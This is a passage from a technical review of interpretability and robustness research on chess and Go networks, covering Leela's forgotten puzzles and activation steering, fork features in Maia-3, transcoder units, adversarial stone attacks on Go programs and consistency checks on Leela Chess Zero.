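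The readouts played against one another, always choosing the most probable move. Their estimated ratings were 993 after layer 5, 1082 after layer 10, 1670 after layer 13, and 2268 for the full network. Most of the improvement comes in the last few layers. For the typical position, a readout's ranking of the moves has little in common with the final ranking until around layer 12.

Sandmann and colleagues also follow single puzzles through the layers. In one that involves a knight fork (a different position from the opening example), the probability of the winning knight check on d6 stays below 3% from layer 3 to layer 12, then rises to 24% at layer 13 and 65% in the final output. Reading the earlier layers this way would not have revealed that the network was about to solve the puzzle. A middle layer that gives the move a low probability may still contain the relevant information, in a form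 that the policy head can't use until later layers convert it.

### Puzzles that Leela solves and then gets wrong

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if the right first move ranks first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. They applied nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues and also required Leela to find the rest of the line after the first move. They found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solves. The same gap between intermediate layers and final output appeared in Leela networks of other sizes.

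This definition is generous, because the top-ranked move changes often between readouts and the right move may rank first in one of them by luck. In 3,781 of the forgotten puzzles, or 44%, the right move ranked first at the second-to-last layer. In 63.4% it still ranked first after the attention step of the last layer, so only the final MLP could have displaced it. These late reversals are harder to attribute to luck.

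The researchers then repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. Patching gave the same pattern with somewhat smaller effects, as expected when the right move's probability is already low and can't fall much further. By their criterion, the third move's square mattered in 85.9% of the puzzles where they could run the test. The table compares the two groups on the other measures.

| | Solved | Forgotten |
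|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | 23,601 | 8,648 |
| Highest accuracy of the third-move probe | 90% | 79% |
| Value head's chance of winning, before the right move | 63.0% | 21.6% |
| Value head's chance of winning, after the right move | 88.6% | 75.6% |

To see whether the intermediate solutions depend on look-ahead, Sandmann and colleagues cut connections in the attention heads and read the second-to-last layer again. They used 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the right move ranked first at that layer.

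| Connections cut | Right move loses first place |
|---|---|
| Third move's square to first move's square, in L12H12 | 29.9% |
| The same connection in both L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% |
| The strongest other connection in L12H12 | 5.8% |
| All 4,095 other connections in L12H12 | 9.8% |

So a good share of the intermediate solutions depend on information about the third move. The researchers treat these rates as lower bounds, since the same information can travel by other routes. Still, the table doesn't show that look-ahead produced the intermediate solution in most of the forgotten puzzles.

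The value head's output gives some reason to doubt that the network has solved these puzzles internally. Before the right move is played, the value head assigns a higher probability to a loss than to a win, and it scores the position highly only after the move is played. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, it scored the position after the right move above the position after Leela's chosen move, but in each of those comparisons the network received a new board with the difficult move already made.

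### Steering against safe play

A sacrifice occurs in 87.3% of the forgotten solutions. More than three quarters begin with a check, and a similar share begin with a capture. In 68.3% of cases, Leela plays a quiet move instead. The filters explain some of the high sacrifice rate, because they select puzzles that a small network can't solve, and those often involve sacrifices. A general set of 10,000 puzzles without those filters gives a fairer comparison. In that set, 57% of the forgotten puzzles and 26% of the solved ones involve a sacrifice.

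Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play. They measured this with the terms of Stockfish 8's evaluation, such as king safety and threats. For a term c, the preference of a layer is

preference(c) = sum over legal moves m of p(m) · [c(after m) − c(before m)]

where p(m) is the probability that the layer's readout gives to m. In 10,000 positions from computer games, later layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. Their preference for attacking moves fell.

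To test whether this tendency causes the errors, Sandmann and colleagues changed the activations directly. They calculated the direction that most increases the final output's preference for a given term, averaged over all squares and 10,000 ordinary positions. They then moved the activations along or against that direction, by the same amount on all 64 squares. The best setting made the network give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats, by changing the activations after layer 13 by half the length of the average activation vector. They chose this setting using the general puzzles. With it, Leela found the right first move in 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles outside that set.

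On the general set, Leela's solve rate rose from 88.6% to 92.5%. It solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. Steering along random directions had a much smaller effect, so disturbing the network alone doesn't explain the gain.

The experiment shows that weakening a preference for safe moves can bring back many solutions that an earlier layer had found but the final output had lost. It is weaker evidence that the steering only removes an obstacle to solutions the network had already found, because the steered network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. The published rates imply that these make up nearly half of the 519 gains. Bolder play helps in puzzles whether or not the network has already found the solution, because the winning move is often a sacrifice or a check.

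The steering may simply favour captures and checks. Sandmann and colleagues found that Stockfish terms more closely tied to these moves tended to work better for steering. But three of the four safety terms, and opponent threats most of all, worked better than this relationship predicts.

The 129 lost puzzles are about 1.5% of those Leela had solved, but puzzles are the positions where caution is most likely to be wrong. The test doesn't measure how much worse the steered network would play in ordinary games, where a player usually needs to respond to an opponent's threat. The full network is rated about 600 points higher than the readout after layer 13, which suggests that the late layers are valuable overall.

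Leela's training doesn't reward the errors either. The policy head learns to match how often the search visits each move. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of the visits went to the right move. They conclude that the network learned a preference that suits the positions in its training games and also applies it to rare positions where that preference is wrong. With enough search, the full program solves most of these puzzles, but the network alone does not.

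The forgotten puzzles also show a limit on what patching and ablation can tell us about a network's behaviour. In one forgotten mate in two, cutting a single connection in L12H12 lowered the probability of the right move from 5.8% to 1.0%. The fall in log-odds is about as large as the average from patching the third move's square in the puzzles Leela solves. By that measure, the network was using information about the mating move, but it chose a wrong move both with and without the connection.

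## Whether a tactic such as a fork is a single feature

The look-ahead experiments don't show how a network represents a fork. It might have a single unit that is active exactly when a knight attacks both king and queen. It might have one unit for "attacks the king" and another for "attacks the queen", with effects that add up. Or it might score every knight move by how good its threats are, with forks near the top of the scale but no clear cutoff between them and other moves. Linear probes can't distinguish these three possibilities, for reasons given earlier.

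### What each possibility predicts

Moving one target out of the knight's reach helps separate these possibilities. The table shows this for Nc7 in the opening example, with invented values for each. Here the graded score is the value of the piece that the knight can capture once the king has moved out of check.

| Black's pieces when White plays Nc7 | Single fork unit | Two units, added | Graded score |
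|---|---|---|---|
| King e8, queen a8 (fork) | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| King e8, queen h4 (check only) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| King g8, queen a8 (queen attack only) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| King g8, queen h4 (neither) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| King e8, rook a8 (fork of king and rook) | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The first four rows allow a simple calculation:

interaction = fork − check only − queen attack only + neither

If the parts simply add, the interaction is zero. For a single fork unit, it equals the unit's full value. A graded score can also have a large interaction, so distinguishing it from a fork unit takes further boards, such as the one in the last row, where the score falls only partway. (A unit for forks of any valuable pieces would stay at 1 there, but it would still have only two values.)

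These edits also change how good the move is. With the king on g8, Black answers Nc7 with Qa1 mate. A network may therefore rate the move lower for reasons unrelated to how it represents forks.

The answer also depends on whether the experimenter measures logits, the raw scores a network gives each move, or the probabilities computed from them. Suppose that giving check adds 2 to a move's logit and attacking the queen adds another 2. A move that would otherwise have a probability of 1% gets about 7% with either threat and about 36% with both, so a network that only adds the effects of separate threats can still give forks a much higher probability.

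### A head that looked like a fork detector

David Litman looked for a representation of forks in Maia-3, the network that predicts human moves, in a series of posts in 2026. He used the smallest version, which has five million parameters and eight layers numbered 0 to 7, and set it to imitate a player rated 2700. For *Fork Around and Find Out Part 1*, he collected 500 positions from Lichess games in which a player forked king and queen with a knight. He included only forks where the knight's move captured nothing and the opponent could not capture the knight.

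Litman used the logit lens to read the fork's logit at 18 points in the network. The logit usually rose sharply after the attention step of layer 5. He recorded the first point where it passed 2.5, a threshold he calls somewhat arbitrary. In *Fork Around and Find Out Part 2*, he repeated the measurement on edited boards.

| Move | Share that first pass the threshold at layer 5's attention step |
|---|---|
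| Fork | 92% |
| Same move, check only | about 70% |
| Same move, queen attack only | 32% |
| Same move, neither | 6% |
| Second-best move on the original board | 18% |

The check accounts for most of the effect. Only 34% of the check-only moves were still the network's first choice, so layer 5 isn't just where the best move emerges. However, these shares only show where the logit passes a threshold and don't measure how high it goes.

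Litman used the definition above to calculate the interaction for the logits themselves. It stayed near zero through most of the network and reached about 1.5 at the end. He concludes that the network mostly assembles a fork from its parts, but he isn't sure whether the final rise is significant.

Litman gives the final value too little weight, because the final logits determine the move. A logit gain of 1.5 multiplies the odds by about 4.5, enough to raise a probability of 20% to 53%. The earlier values are also less informative. As Litman acknowledges, the readout can miss a fork feature that the policy head can't yet use. An average near zero can also occur when positive and negative interactions in individual positions cancel out.

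He then removed the heads of layer 5 one at a time. Without head 5, the fork's logit fell by 2.94 on average, and the fork was no longer the top-ranked move in 62 of 100 positions. Removing any other head in the layer changed the logit by at most 0.14. Because every test move was a knight move, these results suggest that head 5 helps detect knight forks, but don't show whether it responds to forks in general or to knight moves.

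In *Fork Around and Find Out Part 3*, Litman removed the same head in 250 positions where a pawn forked the king and queen, and the logit changed by only +0.10. He also tested knight moves that were neither checks nor captures. In the table, a negative number means the head had been supporting the move.

| Knight move | Average change in logit without the head |
|---|---|
| Fork of king and queen | −2.78 |
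| Good move with a real threat | −0.67 |
| Good quiet move | −0.30 |
| Bad move with a real threat | +0.27 |
| Bad quiet move | +0.78 |

Litman now describes the head as an auditor of knight moves that supports real threats and suppresses pointless moves. It doesn't simply reward attacks on valuable pieces. When a threat wasn't real, for instance because the attacked piece could move away, the head suppressed attacks on queens by 0.56 and on rooks by 0.13, while slightly supporting attacks on pawns.

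This is good evidence against a fork detector in that head and fits a graded score better. However, a "good" move here means the network's own first choice, and a head that raises knight moves will have raised many of the knight moves that ranked first. The four comparison groups also exclude checks, so they don't show how much of the −2.78 comes from the check alone. The averages also don't show whether individual moves are spread across the range between −0.67 and −2.78. Litman gives one example in between, a useful attack on a queen at −1.13.

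### Board edits and the depth of the computation

Litman's preprint of September 2026, *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, uses a larger Maia-3 with 23 million parameters and 16 heads in each of its eight layers. Maia-3 takes a player's rating as an input, so Litman could vary its skill without changing any weights. At each of 19 ratings from 700 to 2500, he removed each of the 128 heads in turn and measured the change Δ in a move's logit. He then calculated

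centre of mass = Σ(layer × |Δ|) / Σ|Δ|

where the sums run over all heads. A higher value means that the heads with the most influence on the move are in deeper layers.

In the 368 positions where a knight fork was always the first choice, the centre of mass was 0.88 layers deeper at the highest rating than at the lowest. The fork's logit also approached its final value later in the network at higher ratings. Litman had predicted the opposite in Part 1, that tactics would emerge earlier as skill rose.

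He then edited the boards to leave only the check, only the attack on the queen, or a double attack on two other pieces. The table gives the shift in layers from rating 700 to 2500.

| Piece making the move | Fork | Check only | Queen attack only | Double attack on other pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | +0.86 | +0.40 | +0.34 | +0.56 |
| Bishop | +0.53 | +0.28 | +0.18 | +0.26 |
| Rook | +0.52 | +0.34 | +0.29 | +0.27 |

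For the knight, the fork's shift is larger than the other two combined (0.86 versus 0.74). Litman calls this consistent with a fork feature that is more than the sum of its parts. But the centre of mass measures the depth at which the computation happens, and shifts in depth don't have to be additive even when the effects on the logit are.

In a hypothetical network with two heads, the head in layer 2 always adds 0.5 to a move's logit. The head in layer 6 does nothing at low ratings. At high ratings, it subtracts 0.5 for any knight move, adds 0.5 for a check and adds 0.5 for an attack on the queen. For a knight move with only a check or only a queen attack, the layer 6 head's effects cancel, so the centre of mass stays at layer 2. For a fork, which is both a check and a queen attack, they sum to 0.5 and the centre of mass moves to layer 4, even though the network only adds these effects together.

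If the deep head didn't subtract anything, the shifts would be +2 for each part and +2.67 for the fork. The fork's shift would be less than the sum of the parts' shifts, even though the network would still only add. So comparing the fork's shift with that sum can't show whether a network has a fork feature.

The comparison also doesn't account for a general shift. Nearly everything Litman measured moved deeper as the rating rose, including blunders and quiet moves. In the knight-fork positions, the network's best other move shifted by 0.34 layers. Adding the check-only and queen-only shifts counts this general movement twice, but the fork's shift includes it only once. Correcting for this raises the fork's excess from 0.12 layers to about 0.46.

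This correction favours Litman's inference, but the result depends heavily on the baseline. For rooks, the uncorrected shift for a fork is 0.52, smaller than the 0.63 sum of its parts, and the correction reverses that result too. The best other move is only a rough substitute for the missing comparison, the same knight move with neither target in reach.

A knight move that attacks two lesser pieces produces a larger shift than one that attacks only the king or only the queen. Attacking two pieces at once therefore seems to matter in itself for knights, even when neither piece is a king or queen. Bishops and rooks don't show this pattern.

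Two heads, one in layer 5 and one in layer 7, account for 30% of the total effect on knight forks at rating 2500. The layer 5 head seems to attend most strongly from a valuable piece's square to squares where a knight would fork it and another piece. That would make it close to a fork detector, but this description is based on attention in a single position. The layer 5 head in the smaller network also had a pattern shaped like a knight's moves, and it turned out to deal with knight moves in general rather than forks specifically.

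The reports don't agree on whether a whole tactic exceeds its parts, but they don't strictly conflict, because they use different networks, ratings and measures. One author produced them all using similar code and selection rules, so they aren't independent checks on one another. Litman suggests settling the question with transcoders, which break a layer's computation into smaller units.

### Sparse units and written rules

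Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, used transcoders on a Leela network called BT4, which has 15 layers. A transcoder learns to reproduce the output of an MLP from the same input, using only a few active units:

z = TopK(W_E x + b_E)

ŷ = W_D z + b_D

Here x is the MLP's input on one square, and W_E, b_E, W_D and b_D are learned parameters. TopK keeps the 30 largest of 16,384 values and sets the rest to zero. The output ŷ is a weighted sum of the active units' directions. Training makes ŷ as close as possible to the MLP's real output.

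Attention needs a different replacement because it moves information between squares. Lin and colleagues trained sparse attention units, each of which has its own attention pattern and carries a single number:

z_i = Σ_j A_ij (w · x_j)

The unit's activation on square i is z_i, A_ij is the attention from square i to square j, and w is a learned direction. Each term in the sum is one square's contribution. Again, only 30 of 16,384 units are active on a square. The researchers trained both kinds of unit on 800 million squares, or about 12.5 million positions.

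The transcoders account for more than 60% of the variation in the original outputs at every layer, but in the worst layers they may miss a large part of the computation. Their units are still easier to interpret than the network's own neurons. Three chess players rated how consistently each unit or neuron responded to one kind of pattern, and the units averaged 4.15 out of 5, compared with 2.05 for neurons.

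For some units, Lin and colleagues wrote a rule such as "active on squares with an opponent's knight" and compared it with the unit's activations. Precision is the share of the unit's active squares that satisfy the rule, and recall is the share of squares satisfying the rule on which the unit is active. A unit active on exactly the squares that satisfy the rule would score 100% on both.

| Written rule | Precision | Recall |
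|---|---|---|
| Opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| Own pawn | 100% | 100% |
| Square that own knight can reach | 100% | 61.3% |
| Opponent's piece that own pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| Opponent's rook or queen may give check here within two moves | 98.3% | 39.5% |
| Own queen can give check next to the enemy king | 83.5% | 33.1% |
| Own queen can capture a pawn with check, or own side can capture a queen | 74.0% | 7.7% |
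| Skewer of own rook or queen | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| Opponent's queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| Own queen or rook can give check here | 64.5% | 75.2% |

The piece detectors are as discrete as the test can show. Detecting pieces is also the easiest task, since the input already encodes which piece is on each square. None of the rules describes a fork. The closest one describes a skewer, in which a check forces the king to move and exposes the piece behind it.

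A precision of 71.5% is better than it may sound. Suppose the skewer rule holds on 1 square in 1,000. Among a million squares, the unit would be active on 116 of the 1,000 that satisfy the rule, missing the other 884, and on only about 46 of the 999,000 that don't.

Lin and colleagues attribute the low recall to feature splitting, in which several units divide up a condition that the written rule treats as one. Another of their units supports this explanation, as it is active on the starting square of the network's preferred move with 88% precision and 1.7% recall. The policy head needs that square for every move, so other units presumably carry the information in the remaining cases. Low recall for one unit therefore doesn't show that the network fails to recognize a tactic.

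If tactics split in the same way, a fork would correspond to several narrower units, perhaps for different pieces or parts of the board. To confirm this, researchers would have to test whether the units together cover nearly all forks, since scores for single units don't measure that. Some splitting may also come from the method, because the experimenters choose how many units are available. Only the 30 strongest units on a square stay active, so a unit can switch off even if its condition still holds.

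Splitting doesn't explain why the tactical units are also active where their rules fail. Lin and colleagues already ignore activations below 10% of a unit's maximum, but they suspect that remaining weak activations lower the precision. That fits noise, and it also fits a graded score that responds weakly to near misses. To tell these apart, one would check whether the weak activations occur on boards that almost satisfy the rule. (A later section covers binary and graded neurons in language models.)

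### A missed mate in one

Lin and colleagues examined these units in a position where White's queen on h3, supported by a bishop on d3, can give checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7. BT4 solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles, but here it gives the mating move Qxh7 a lower probability (28.8%) than the pawn capture fxg7+ (35.8%).

Black's rook on f7 doesn't defend the pawn on h7, because a knight on g7 blocks it. One attention unit marks the squares that an opponent's rook covers along its row, and it was active on g7 but not on h7. The researchers copied the unit's activation from g7 to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn. The probability of Qxh7 fell to 9.3%.

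The edit's effect on later units is relevant to whether the network represents tactics as all-or-nothing. Four units related to the queen's attack on h7 switched off completely, but another, which Lin and colleagues interpret as marking squares where the queen or a rook can mate, fell by only 31.5%. If the rook really covered h7, Qxh7 would still be check but no longer mate, so a unit that detects only mate should switch off and one that detects only check should not change. The partial fall looks more like a graded response, but it could also come from conflicting evidence, because the edit changed only one signal and the rest of the network still had information about the real board.

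The bishop's support is spread over several units. Three attention units in layers 1, 7 and 8 carry information from d3 to h7. Cutting that connection in all three lowered the probability of mate only to 23.4%. Subtracting twice the units' contributions lowered it to 0.7%, but this does more than remove the units, because it pushes the activations in the opposite direction. The 23.4% result is therefore the better estimate of how much the network relied on them.

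White's own pawn on g2, which plays no part in the mate, lowered the probability the network gave to Qxh7. Removing the pawn raised that probability to 91.7%. Switching off the own-pawn unit on g2, with the pawn still on the board, raised it to 90.6%. That unit has perfect precision and recall, so even an exact representation of a condition can lead to a wrong response later in the network.

Lin and colleagues explain the hesitation by noting that the pawn protects the queen on h3. Without the pawn, a unit for queen exchanges became 37% less active. But when they directly reduced that unit's activity, the probability of mate rose by only 3.6 percentage points, so the unit alone accounts for little of the 63-point change.

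### Fork units and near misses

Monroe and colleagues make the most direct claim to have found fork units. They trained a transcoder on two middle layers of an earlier version of Maia-3. Many of the transcoder's 8,192 units seemed to correspond to tactics such as forks and pins, with the strongest activations on the squares involved. They interpreted each unit by looking at the positions that activated it most.

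The positions that activate a unit most can show that it responds strongly to forks, but not how many forks it misses or how it responds when a knight attacks only one target. A unit that scores threats on a graded scale could have the same top positions as a fork detector. The transcoder also sets every activation below a learned threshold to zero, though activations above it can grow gradually. A unit can therefore appear to switch on and off because of the transcoder, even if the network's own computation has no such step.

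*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) shows that a few examples that fit a rule can be misleading. Press and Golubev asked language models to explain why one move is better than another using true-or-false rules written as short programs. A good rule should be true in positions that follow the better move and false in those that follow the worse one. They added nearby negatives, which are positions that start along the better line but in which the player later makes a weaker move and loses the advantage.

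One model proposed a rule that checked only for white bishops on c1 and g2. The rule fitted the examples the model had seen, but it also held on every nearby negative. A rule's score is its lowest accuracy on the three groups of new positions, so this one scored zero. With direct prompting, average scores ranged from 3% to 17%. When the models first built a collection of rules and tested them on 200,000 positions, the averages rose to between 17% and 30%, still below the roughly 35% that random answers on each board would average.

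The study doesn't test whether a network has a fork feature. Its rules come from language models, and Press and Golubev don't claim that these rules match an engine's internal reasoning. The study also excludes positions with a king in check or an obvious way to win material, which removes forks of king and queen.

Their nearby negatives would still test sparse units more strictly. Lin and colleagues checked their rules on ordinary positions, where most squares that don't satisfy a tactical rule look nothing like the tactic. One could test a fork unit on the boards from the opening example, with the queen on a8, a6, b8 or h4. Recording the unit's activation on each board, not just whether it passes a threshold, would show whether the activation drops to zero or falls partway when the fork disappears.

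## Input changes that should not alter the answer

Probes, patches and sparse units all require access to a network's activations. A simpler test is to edit the input without changing the correct answer, such as by moving the h-pawn in the opening example, and check whether the output stays the same. If the network changes its move, something besides the condition that decides the answer is affecting its output, even if a probe can read that condition from its layers.

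### From images to board games

The best-known tests of this kind come from image recognition. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, trace them to papers by Christian Szegedy and colleagues in 2013 and Ian Goodfellow and colleagues in 2014. Changes too small for a person to notice can make a network mislabel a picture, and the altered pictures are called adversarial examples. An attacker usually finds one by limiting how far the pixels may change and then following the gradient, the direction in which a tiny change to the input affects the output most. Attacks on language models came later and often replace words with synonyms, such as changing "terrible acting" to "awful acting".

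Board games such as Go need a different definition of a small change, because every edit to the board is visible. A stone is either on a point or not, so an attacker can't make slight changes to the input by following a gradient and has to try whole edits. A single edit may change who is winning, so someone has to check that the right answer is still the same. The best programs also play far better than people, so an apparent mistake may be a good move that nobody understands.

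### Adding stones that don't matter

Lan and colleagues worked with Go, in which players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move, but a player can capture a group by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Late in a game, large areas clearly belong to one player, and adding another stone there usually changes nothing, while few edits to a chess position are as harmless.

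The attack adds either one stone of each colour or a single stone, after which the other player passes so that the turn doesn't change. Lan and colleagues used a stronger player to confirm that the added stones are meaningless. This was KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, running 800 simulations (steps of the search) per move. The table gives their thresholds, with the chance of winning on a scale from 0 to 1.

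| Requirement | Threshold |
|---|---|
| The examiner gives the original and edited boards nearly the same chance of winning | at most 0.1 apart |
| The program under attack is right on the original board | within 0.15 of the examiner |
| The program under attack is wrong on the edited board | at least 0.5 from the examiner, or 0.7 in a stricter test |

Suppose the examiner gives the player to move a 90% chance on the original board and an 88% chance on the edited one. A network that outputs 84% for the original board and 30% for the edited one meets all three requirements.

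That example is a value attack, which targets the predicted chance of winning. A policy attack targets the choice of move, and the examiner judges how much the chosen move lowers the chance of winning. To make the error easy for people to recognize, the program's original move must also still be good on the edited board, and its new move must already have been bad on the original one.

The examiner also runs on a network, so the added stones could mislead it too. Lan and colleagues therefore had it evaluate the edited board a second time, after playing the best move from the original board, and kept the higher of the two values. This lets the examiner find errors even in the network it runs on.

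In one Go example, Black can play at E1 and kill a large group of white stones. After the attack adds stones at B19 and P1, KataGo with 50 simulations plays E11 instead, which saves four black stones but gives up the much larger gain. Amateurs can see that this is wrong.

A game yields about 600,000 edited boards on average, and checking them all with the examiner would take too long. The thresholds allow a faster first check. If the network's value for an edited board is at least 0.5 from the examiner's, and the examiner's values for the edited and original boards differ by at most 0.1, then the network's value for the edited board must be at least 0.4 from the examiner's value for the original. The examiner has already computed that value, so only the network needs to evaluate the edited board. Discarding boards without this 0.4 gap eliminates more than 99% of the candidates.

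### Success against networks and against search

Lan and colleagues attacked the networks of four Go programs, run without search, using 99 games played by AlphaGo programs and human professionals. An attack on a game succeeds if it finds at least one edited board that meets the requirements. The table gives the success rates at the 0.5 threshold.

| Network | Value, one stone | Value, up to two stones | Policy, one stone | Policy, up to two stones |
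|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 99% | 100% | 70% | 92% |
| Leela Zero | 90% | 98% | 92% | 97% |
| ELF OpenGo | 92% | 100% | 93% | 97% |
| CGI | 100% | 100% | 87% | 96% |

At the stricter threshold of 0.7, two stones were still enough in 82% to 93% of games for the policy and 84% to 100% for the value.

KataGo is by far the strongest of the four programs, and its policy was the hardest to attack, but its value predictions were not. At the 0.7 threshold, the value attack against KataGo succeeded on 94% of games, compared with 84% for Leela Zero, which KataGo beats more than 99% of the time.

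Amateur games from an online server were about as vulnerable as professional ones, so the failures aren't limited to positions from expert play. One-sided games were harder to attack. When KataGo's larger network played a much weaker opponent, the one-stone policy attack failed in all 20 games, probably because one side was too far ahead for a wrong move to matter.

Lan and colleagues tested how much search helps by attacking KataGo at several search settings on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself. With one simulation, KataGo uses the network alone, without search.

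| Simulations per move | Value attack, up to two stones | Policy attack, one stone | Policy attack, up to two stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| 5 | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 89% | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 58% | 21% | 68% |

The abstract gives 58% as the share of games in which KataGo with 50 simulations plays a losing move. In the detailed results, however, that figure is for the value attack (11 of 19 games), and the policy attack reached 68% (13 of 19).

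A little search hardly helps, because the policy head determines which moves the search examines. If it gives the right move almost no probability, 50 simulations may never reach that move, as happened with the winning moves in Nim. Lan and colleagues argue that 50 simulations can be enough for superhuman play, but programs in serious use often run far more, and the trend in the table suggests that the attack would keep getting harder as simulations increase.

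Three amateur players checked 100 of the examples. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them, and agreed on the rest after longer thought and discussion. They recognized the new move as a mistake in every case when the target was a network without search, but in only 70% when the target used search, because search tends to avoid the crudest errors. The players also had the program's original move as a hint, so the mistakes may be less obvious to someone who sees only the edited board.

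The method also worked in NoGo, a game related to Go. Lan and colleagues had no human NoGo experts to consult, so they used a traditional search program as the weak judge. The network under attack had beaten that program in all 1,000 games they played. In 10 of 20 games, the attack still found errors that the weaker program could identify.

### The added stones are also the latest moves

Like the chess networks described earlier, Go networks usually receive the last several positions as well as the current one. The attack adds its stones at the end of the move list, so it changes both the board and the most recent moves. A player often has to respond to the opponent's latest move, and a network may have learned to favor moves near it. In the one-stone attack, the history also contains a pass, which is rare in the middle of a game.

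Lan and colleagues noticed this when they went through their examples. In the position with the move at E1, the network finds the right move without any search if it receives White's stone at E3 as the latest move other than the added ones. They therefore tried averaging the policy over two orders of the same moves:

robust policy(a) = ½ · [p(a | original order) + p(a | changed order)]

Here p is the probability of move a. The changed order puts some earlier moves last. On the 19 self-play games, the success rate against KataGo's network fell from 84% to 58% with one stone and from 100% to 89% with up to two.

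Some of the failures come from the network's reliance on recent moves. The experiment doesn't show how many, because averaging two outputs that err on different boards makes an attack harder whatever causes the errors. After reordering, two stones still fooled the network in 17 of the 19 games, which suggests the stones themselves can mislead it too. A cleaner control would put the added stones early in the move list and keep the real last move at the end. Jenner and colleagues avoided the problem in chess by using a version of Leela that plays without a move history.

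### Worst-case and typical sensitivity

A success rate of 92% doesn't mean that KataGo's network fails after 92% of meaningless edits. It means that an attacker who can choose among hundreds of thousands of boards nearly always finds one that works. If the network failed independently on one edited board in 100,000, the chance of at least one failure among 600,000 boards would be

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^600,000 ≈ 99.8%

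Even at a rate of one board in a million, an attacker would succeed in about 45% of games. The AND function discussed earlier has a similar gap between its highest and average sensitivity.

The number of boards the attack had to try roughly indicates typical sensitivity. The value attack succeeded on every game against both KataGo and CGI, but it tried an average of 6,152 boards against KataGo and only 40 against CGI. The policy attack on KataGo took about 128,000. The attack starts from the end of each game and stops at its first success, so these boards are not a random sample. The counts still suggest that a randomly chosen meaningless stone rarely changes KataGo's move into a losing one, while CGI's value predictions fail far more often.

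Which measure matters depends on how positions arise. An opponent who can choose the position cares about the worst case, and an ordinary user cares about the typical one. Lan and colleagues had no way to steer a real game into the positions they found. (The next section covers KataGo's failures on circular groups of stones, which opponents have brought about in play.)

### Equivalent positions in Leela Chess Zero

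Measuring a network's typical sensitivity requires a sample of positions that were not chosen because the network fails on them. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) reports such a test on Leela Chess Zero. The test needs no stronger evaluator, because it compares Leela's evaluations only with each other. If Leela gives two equivalent positions very different evaluations, at least one evaluation is wrong, even if nobody knows which.

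They used four checks:

- Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling rights leaves the value unchanged, because only pawns and castling depend on the direction of play.
- Giving White's pieces to Black and Black's to White, with the other player to move, produces the same position with the roles reversed.
- If a player has only one legal move, playing it can't change the expected result.
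- Playing the move that Leela itself considers best should hardly change the evaluation.

Leela searched 400 positions, or nodes, for each evaluation, which is enough for superhuman play. Fluri and colleagues took 400,000 middlegame positions from master games for three of the checks. For the rotations and reflections, they generated 200,000 boards, each giving both sides the same four non-pawn pieces. Evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The table gives the share of positions in which two evaluations differed by more than each amount.

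| Check | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected boards | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapped colours | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Small disagreements were common on rotated boards, but differences above 0.5 occurred in only about 180 of 200,000 cases. Rotating the board or swapping the colours changed the player's estimated chance of winning by up to 69 percentage points.

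The two studies measure their thresholds on different scales. Lan and colleagues required an error of 0.5 in the chance of winning, which corresponds to 1.0 on Leela's scale. In each check, fewer than one in 10,000 positions showed a difference that large.

The near-perfect result for swapped colours probably comes more from the input format than from anything Leela learned. Programs like Leela usually turn the board to face the player to move, so the network receives almost the same input after the swap. The format does not undo rotations in this way. The rotated positions also have no pawns, which is rare in games, so their unfamiliarity may explain part of the higher rate.

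Comparing Leela's evaluations before and after its recommended move is a slightly different test. If the move is a blunder, playing it changes the true value of the position, and the later evaluation may be correct. In one position from a master game, Leela recommended a rook move to e8 for Black and gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After the move, its estimate fell to 0% because White could now force mate. Leela's error was in judging the original position, not in reacting to an irrelevant change.

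Fluri and colleagues varied the amount of search only for this check.

| Nodes searched | Differences above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (network alone) | 53.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 1,600 | 10.5% | 0.06% | under 0.01% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.03% | under 0.01% |

The first hundred nodes remove most of the large disagreements. Improvement is slower after that, and going from 400 to 3,200 nodes reduces failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the threshold. Leela's consistency in play is therefore poor evidence about the network alone, for which disagreements of more than 0.5 were about a hundred times as common as for the program with 400 nodes. A similar table for rotated boards would be more informative about what the network encodes.

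A further experiment used a genetic algorithm to search for the worst cases. The algorithm keeps the boards with the largest disagreements, mixes their pieces and makes small random changes, then repeats the process. With 1,600 nodes per evaluation, differences above 0.5 appeared in 0.05% of randomly sampled boards and in 0.2% to 0.5% of boards from three runs of the genetic algorithm. Differences above 0.05 were less common with the algorithm, at about 9% compared with 15% for random sampling.

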